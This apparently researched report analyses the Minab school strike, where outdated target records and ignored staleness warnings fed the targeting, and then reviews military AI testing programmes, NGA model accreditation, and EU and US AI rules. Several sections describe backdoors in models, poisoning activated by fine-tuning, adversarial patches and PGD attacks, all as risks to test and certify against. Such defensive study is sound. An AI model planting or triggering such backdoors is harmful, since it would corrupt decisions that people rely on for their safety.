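On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with children inside. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, has recorded at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils.

The school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

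On 11 March the newspaper reported the preliminary findings of the military's own investigation, citing people briefed on it. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the school as a military target. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against NGA's images, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

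A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, later found that at least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no connection to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry, and kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target, according to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026).

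In July CNN reported that the people approving strikes had also been warned. Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly flagged intelligence on targets in Iran as years old and in need of rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Zachary Cohen, reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. All of this comes from anonymous sources, three of them in CNN's case.

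### What officials said about AI

The investigators looked at whether AI had caused the mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike was probably a human error of a kind common in war. They said Anthropic's language model Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Former officials and others interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people.

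A Bloomberg investigation in September gave AI a larger role in the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI among the causes. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. After the strike, it added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The headline of the newsletter that reports these details, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), overstates AI's role, since the officials named several causes.

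The March and September accounts can both be true. The wrong label came from the old record, as officials said in March, and some staff may still have trusted the software to catch the error. There is no published report that an image model mistook the school for something else, or even examined it.

### No published report

The general who led the Pentagon's investigation gave CENTCOM a first version of the findings in April, according to Cohen. In a letter of 13 July, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), a group of senators asked for the complete report within a week. Bloomberg reported in October that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released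 its findings.

The military also left out part of its usual follow-up. After a notable strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages, the last of which is a DIA review of all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this third stage by early July. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it, but the sources disagreed, saying that the two could have run at the same time.

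President Trump suggested in July, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated". Forged wartime images make such doubts easier to raise.

### A correct detection attached to an old record

Software uses coordinates to match objects that a detection model identifies by appearance with database records of how each place is used. In a hypothetical case, a model detects a building with a confidence of 0.97, and the software adds the label "naval facility" from a ten-year-old record. An officer then sees "naval facility, 0.97", although the score applies only to the detection of a building.

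The detector is right, because there is a building. But the 0.97 covers only the building, while the officer may take it to cover the label as well. If 1% of military sites change their use each year, the chance that a ten-year-old label still holds is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The chance that the whole line is correct is then

0.97 × 0.90 = 0.87

and in a list of 1,000 such targets, nearly 100 would have the wrong label. The 1% is an assumption, and the true rate surely varies between countries and kinds of site. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* makes the same point about Minab without the arithmetic. If Maven took in the old DIA labels with no further check, the software did not create the error but may have given it a false air of analytical confidence.

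None of the protections for images and models would have caught this. The image would have been up to date with a valid signature, the model would have had no backdoor, and the building it marked would have been real. Radar would have confirmed that the building was there. Integrity checks therefore have to cover the dates and databases behind an output as well as the pixels.

An agency could start by storing the date of the newest image or report in which someone confirmed what the place was. The school's record may well have looked recent because staff kept reviewing it, but a review adds nothing if the reviewer only rereads the old entry. Software can calculate the age of the information from the confirmation date and block any target above a set limit. A warning that a commander can click away is weaker, as CNN's report indicates.

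Change detection could help as well. For sites the military already knows, software can compare the image behind the record with a new one and send every site that has changed to an analyst. This requires high-resolution commercial images to detect details such as fences, which are far narrower than a 10-metre Sentinel-2 pixel. In the procedure Semafor describes, human reviewers look over the targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and request a computer comparison of old and new images only if they notice something odd. But reviewers with outdated information have little reason to find anything odd. Running the comparison first, on every fixed target, would mean it no longer depended on reviewers noticing a problem.

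The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps. These checks would cost little, and the school had its own website. But an enemy can label a barracks as a school on a map that anyone can edit, or paint a playground beside the barracks. A mismatch with a public map should therefore put the target on hold until a person has investigated, but it should not by itself decide whether the target is valid.

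Unchecked geospatial information caused targeting errors before AI models were in use. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

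The usual safeguard against wrong detections is to require a person to approve each detection. There is good evidence that people can do this well. Analysts were clearly more accurate than Maven in the Pentagon's older figures, and an analyst spotted the change at Minab seven years before the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

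There is also strong evidence that time pressure weakens this safeguard. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, staff used Maven to do work on target lists in minutes that had once taken hours. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have very little time to check that targets are legitimate, and that "mistakes will be made". The ignored warnings are the most direct evidence, because in that case the check worked and commanders overrode it to go faster.

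Staff cuts made the problem worse. The Intercept (2026) reports that CENTCOM's team for preventing and investigating civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Deference to machines is harder to prove from this case. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) lists over-reliance on AI recommendations and a failure to verify them independently as known risks of such systems, and says Minab would illustrate them if AI was involved. Bloomberg's sources describe a slightly different problem, in which staff expected the software to raise an alarm and took the lack of one to mean that nothing was wrong. A system that does not check the age of records never flags an old one, so users need to know exactly which checks it runs. Each target's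 page could list the checks and mark any that were not run as "not checked".

Having an officer, a lawyer and a commander all review a target does not help much if they read the same entry. Just Security notes that a legal review based on the old DIA label would not have revealed the mistake. To catch such mistakes, reviewers need a recent image or another source, and enough time to look at it.

Comparing targets' records with their newest images takes less time than the pace of the war suggests. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per target, 1,000 targets take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people. The New York Times reports that the DIA and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's commands. They have other work, and the order for a large attack came only days before it began. But time pressure is a much better excuse for mistakes about a truck that will soon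 leave than for mistakes about the school, which analysts could have checked at any time in the years it was in the database.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks a decision afterwards, whoever made it. He also said that unchallenged false assumptions have often caused civilian deaths, and that AI which merely copies current practice can speed up such errors. Without checks, a military cannot tell whether its software makes these mistakes rarer or more common. In 2024, after earlier strikes in Iraq and Syria, CENTCOM publicly credited Maven for the first time with helping to find the targets of specific strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes in Iraq had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student. Outsiders cannot tell from that admission whether a detection,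 a record or the blast itself was to blame.

### Public test programmes for battlefield AI

The United States has funded research on deliberate attacks against military AI, and much of it is public. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) programme. It aimed to explain why models are easy to fool, build defences that work against many kinds of attack, and test those defences in realistic conditions.

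GARD's most useful products are tools that an agency can use on its own models. Armory is a testbed that runs the same attacks against different defences, so that the results are comparable. Its datasets include the xView satellite images that the RAND team used for its patches, and a set of paired radar and optical images. APRICOT is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, but they were taken at ground level and so provide little evidence about patches seen from above. GARD also supported the development of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences.

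IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019 to develop ways of finding backdoors in trained models. NIST, the US standards institute, ran it as a series of contests. In each round, teams received a large set of models and were told which ones had a backdoor, which was about half of them. They built detectors, which NIST then tested on models the teams had not seen. Some detectors look for patterns in a model's weights that suggest a backdoor, and others try to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does.

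The contests showed that detectors can work well when the suspect models resemble the ones the detectors were trained on. An agency that downloads a single encoder has no set of similar models with known backdoors to train a detector on. Teams also found "natural" triggers, patterns that make a model fail consistently although nobody planted them. A detector that reconstructs triggers may therefore flag a clean model.

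DARPA's newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), began in 2025 and comes closest to testing what a commander would want to know, which is whether AI-equipped systems would withstand enemy attack. It aims to set up a team to attack AI-equipped ground vehicles and drones as an enemy might, combining physical tricks and adversarial examples with hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA has good reason to keep a detailed list of successful attacks secret, because it would help an enemy.

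The three programmes have released tools, datasets and research papers, but no attack results for the detectors in Maven. They test models, so they would not reveal an outdated entry in a target database. The Pentagon's report on Minab would be the most direct evidence on that problem, and Kaine asked the department in a letter to explain in the report why nobody acted on the analyst's concern.

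## Accreditation, standards and law

NGA, which runs Maven's detection models, has its own scheme for approving models. Civilian agencies in Europe and the United States must instead follow laws and government-wide rules, which cover some uses of satellite maps but leave out others that matter just as much.

### How NGA approves a model

Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters on 30 August 2024 about a pilot called the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM, which NGA formally launched on 3 September. His main concern was positive identification, meaning certainty that an object is what the analyst thinks it is. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, he warned that a mistake could lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". NGA hoped the rest of the Defense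 Department would eventually adopt the same standards.

In its launch announcement, NGA (2024) described accreditation as an evaluation of the "methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". A separate training course asks developers and users to sign a pledge to work responsibly. Whitworth also linked the scheme to people's conduct, saying that anyone who touches the code should understand that "we're staying principled" (Federal News Network, *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition*, 2024).

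By May 2025, NGA had set criteria for a model card, a short standard document that typically gives a model's purpose, training data and test results. It had also accredited two models, one used by its own part of Maven and one developed by an intelligence community partner. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, invited others to apply and promised a quick process, unlike "an onerous authority-to-operate", the formal security approval that US government software needs before it runs on official networks.

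NGA opened the scheme to companies on a larger scale in 2026. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) calls this the A-GAME Computer Vision Model Accreditation Campaign and gives its end date as 21 July. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process, which is probably the same campaign and would have started on 22 April. A company that first heard of the campaign in the deputy director's speech on 3 May had 79 days left. SpaceNews adds that firms with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for contracts, because buyers would regard those models as vetted for operational use.

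Both accounts come from the trade press. In June 2026, NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page mentioned AGAIM only in a summary of a 2024 news article, with no criteria, model card or list of accredited models. In May, NGA's current director, Michele Bredenkamp, promised a broader AI framework that would also cover "maturing AI governance", according to Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026).

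### After an update

A good method makes good models more likely, but an agency runs a specific set of model weights, with a specific threshold and way of preparing the images. A supplier can change any of these after accreditation without changing the method.

An update to an accredited detector can raise its overall accuracy and still make it worse for the decision it supports. Suppose the accredited version is right about 9,000 of 10,000 test buildings, and the update is right about 9,100. The update's 900 errors could all be on buildings that the accredited version got right. If those buildings are mostly schools, the update is worse for decisions about schools. To check for this, the agency has to run both versions on the same images and list every case that went from right to wrong.

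An update can also activate an attack, as fine-tuning did in the Poison-then-Hide experiments. An assessor who tested the downloaded encoder before fine-tuning would have found almost no sign of the backdoor.

NGA has a practical reason to accredit methods rather than individual models. Whitworth described a field system called GAMBLER, with which troops can train a new detection model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. A 90-day process is too slow for that. But the method's accreditation would then have to include a quick automatic test of each new model and a checksum that ties the test result to the model file in use.

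NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, takes the opposite approach by running volunteers' models in a closed test environment on data that the developers have not seen. The first three tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). A similar test for satellite models would complement AGAIM, though its results would apply only to the versions tested.

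Accrediting a developer's method would not reveal whether someone had later replaced the model's weights file. The NGA Office of Inspector General (2025) rated the agency's overall information security programme "not effective" and found unauthorised software on its networks. A person who can install such software may also be able to replace a weights file. The office did not examine AGAIM or report that anyone had tampered with a model.

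### A vocabulary for attacks

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, gives buyers and suppliers common terms. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

A contract that requires a "robust" change-detection model should name the attack the model must withstand, for example a white-box projected gradient descent (PGD) attack at prediction time, through the encoder and the head, with a budget of 2/255. Otherwise, the supplier could support the claim of robustness with a test on random noise, which hardly affects even the models that PGD defeats.

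### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so developers will depend on technical standards to determine what level is appropriate.

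Those standards are late, which is the main reason the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the uses listed in its Annex III. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Parliament and the Council agreed on in May 2026, moves this to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

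Annex III does not mention satellite images, so a map's status depends on its use.

| Use | Closest entry in the Act | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking villages for rescue teams | Setting priorities for dispatching emergency services | High-risk, if the maker intends the map for this |
| Deciding which households get flood aid | Eligibility for essential public assistance | Probably high-risk |
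| Farm payments per hectare | Eligibility for essential public assistance | Probably not, because the Act's examples are healthcare, social security and housing, not business subsidies |
| Crop insurance | Insurance risk and pricing, for life and health policies only | Not high-risk |
| Finding military targets | None | Outside the Act |

The last row follows from the Act's exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a navy lends its ship detector to a fisheries inspectorate, the Act applies to that civilian use.

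A maker can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Suppliers of damage maps are likely to argue this, since they usually describe their maps as aids to setting priorities. The argument is weak if dispatchers have no time to look at anything besides the map.

For most listed uses, including the ones in the table, the maker checks its own compliance without needing outside approval. After a substantial modification, the maker has to repeat the check unless it planned and documented the change in advance. NGA hasn't published an explicit rule like this about updates to AGAIM.

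The EU AI Act normally requires suppliers of components to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information it needs. It exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, which a satellite encoder probably isn't. An agency that builds a flood-aid system on Prithvi, an open encoder, would therefore have no right to the developers' help in dealing with the risk of a poisoned encoder.

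The EU AI Act lets people affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system ask for an explanation of the system's role. This right doesn't cover a European farmer whose insurer misreads a satellite image, though data protection law or the insurance contract may help.

### US rules for high-impact AI

The American rules apply to how a federal agency uses an AI system, whoever made it. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. An AI-generated map would fit that definition if a federal flood-aid programme paid households according to it, but might not if an official consulted it alongside inspectors' reports.

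The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Unlike Article 15, the memorandum does not list types of attack, so an agency could test a map thoroughly on ordinary images and never try an adversarial one.

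It also excludes national security systems, so the rules for civilian AI in both Europe and the United States leave out military targeting, the use in which mistakes are hardest to reverse. The law of armed conflict still requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

### Standards for maps and training data

ISO 19157, the international standard for geographic data quality, helps agencies describe map errors consistently. It separates missing or surplus objects, breaches of the data's own rules, wrong positions, wrong labels and wrong dates. The record that still labelled the school in Minab as a military site had a correct position but an out-of-date label. A single accuracy figure for the whole database would not have shown which of the two was wrong. The standard doesn't set minimum quality levels, so a map can comply fully and still be too poor for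 its purpose.

The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), an industry standards body, has a format for training data called TrainingDML-AI. The format records where the images came from, who labelled them and by what procedure, and what changed between versions of the dataset. If a flood office learns that one contractor falsified 30 of its 600 tiles, the office can use this record to find every other tile the contractor labelled and every version that contains them. A dishonest contractor can also enter false information in the record, so the office still has to recheck a random sample of labels.

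### An assurance case for flood payments

An agency cannot tell from these rules alone whether a particular map is good enough for a particular decision. An assurance case is meant to answer that question with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers have long used such cases for safety, and British regulators began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

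Suppose a map marks 4,000 of the 20,000 houses near a river as flooded, and the province wants to pay each of those households €2,000 without visiting first. The main claim has to be specific enough that someone could prove it wrong. It might be that version 3.2 of the map is fit to trigger these payments because at most 5% of the marked houses were dry and the map missed at most 5% of the flooded ones.

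| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The images show this flood and nobody has altered them | Operator's signed hashes, acquisition times, log of processing steps | A hash that doesn't match; images taken before the water peaked |
| Nobody with a stake in the payments shaped the training data | Record of who labelled what, relabelled random sample, encoder checksum | A labeller who owns houses in the area; test labels from the same source as the training labels |
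| The model works on scenes like this one | Tests under cloud and under PGD, comparison with a radar map, list of cases that the last update changed | Any change to the weights, threshold or image preparation after the tests |
| The error rates are within the limits | Visits to random houses, drawn after the map was final | Houses that inspectors couldn't reach; inspectors who knew what the map showed |
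| A household that the map missed can get paid | Letters to all 20,000 households, a visit within two weeks, a reviewer who didn't make the map | Few appeals from streets that were plainly under water |

Evidence can be true and still fail to support a claim. For example, matching hashes can show that a set of images is unaltered, but the satellite may have taken them two days too early. Whoever writes the assurance case should therefore list possible defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim, before collecting the evidence. Someone else should then look for more.

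The fourth sub-claim shows how the case can change a decision. Inspectors visit 400 random houses that the map marks as flooded and find 12 dry, or 3%. They visit 600 of the other 16,000 and find 6 flooded, or 1%, which suggests that the map missed about 160 houses. The missed share is:

160 / (3,880 + 160) = 4.0%

Both figures are under 5%, but they come from a sample, so the true figures could be higher. At 95% confidence, fewer than about 4.9% of the marked houses were dry, so the first half of the claim holds. However, up to 1.97% of the unmarked houses could have flooded. That would be about 315 houses, or 7.5% of all the flooded ones, so the second half of the claim has not been shown.

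If inspectors kept finding flooding in 1% of the unmarked houses, the province would need around 3,000 visits to support the 5% limit. It could instead weaken the claim to 8%, or count only households still unpaid after appeals. The last option would require evidence that missed households do appeal. Without a written claim, the province would probably have reported 4% and gone ahead.

If a main claim has five independent sub-claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The main claim can still be true if one sub-claim is false. For example, random visits would probably reveal a poisoned model that misread whole villages, even if the check of the training data had missed the poisoning, but they would probably not reveal a backdoor that affected 20 houses.

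### Whether certificates make people careless

Critics of accreditation argue that a certificate makes people stop looking for problems. The crash of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, is strong evidence for this. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors, largely because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. They treated it as paperwork and missed the fire hazard.

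Some US Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated target information. An "accredited" label on a satellite model could easily lead to similar assumptions, with an officer taking it to cover the database entry next to the detection as well. Suppliers who gain a bidding advantage from the label have little reason to correct that impression.

Defenders reply that developers disclose very little unless they are asked for evidence. The search by Lehmann and colleagues supports this, finding that papers presenting geospatial foundation models almost never report robustness checks or calibration. A form with a box for each would at least make the omissions visible, and it would give an agency something to hold a supplier to when the model fails.

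The defenders have the better argument when the people relying on a model can read the assessors' findings. AGAIM may well force disclosure to NGA, but outsiders can't tell which model versions NGA has accredited or which attacks, if any, the assessors tried. Some secrecy is justified, but NGA could publish each accredited model's version number, its test date and the kinds of test nobody ran without revealing how the model performed.
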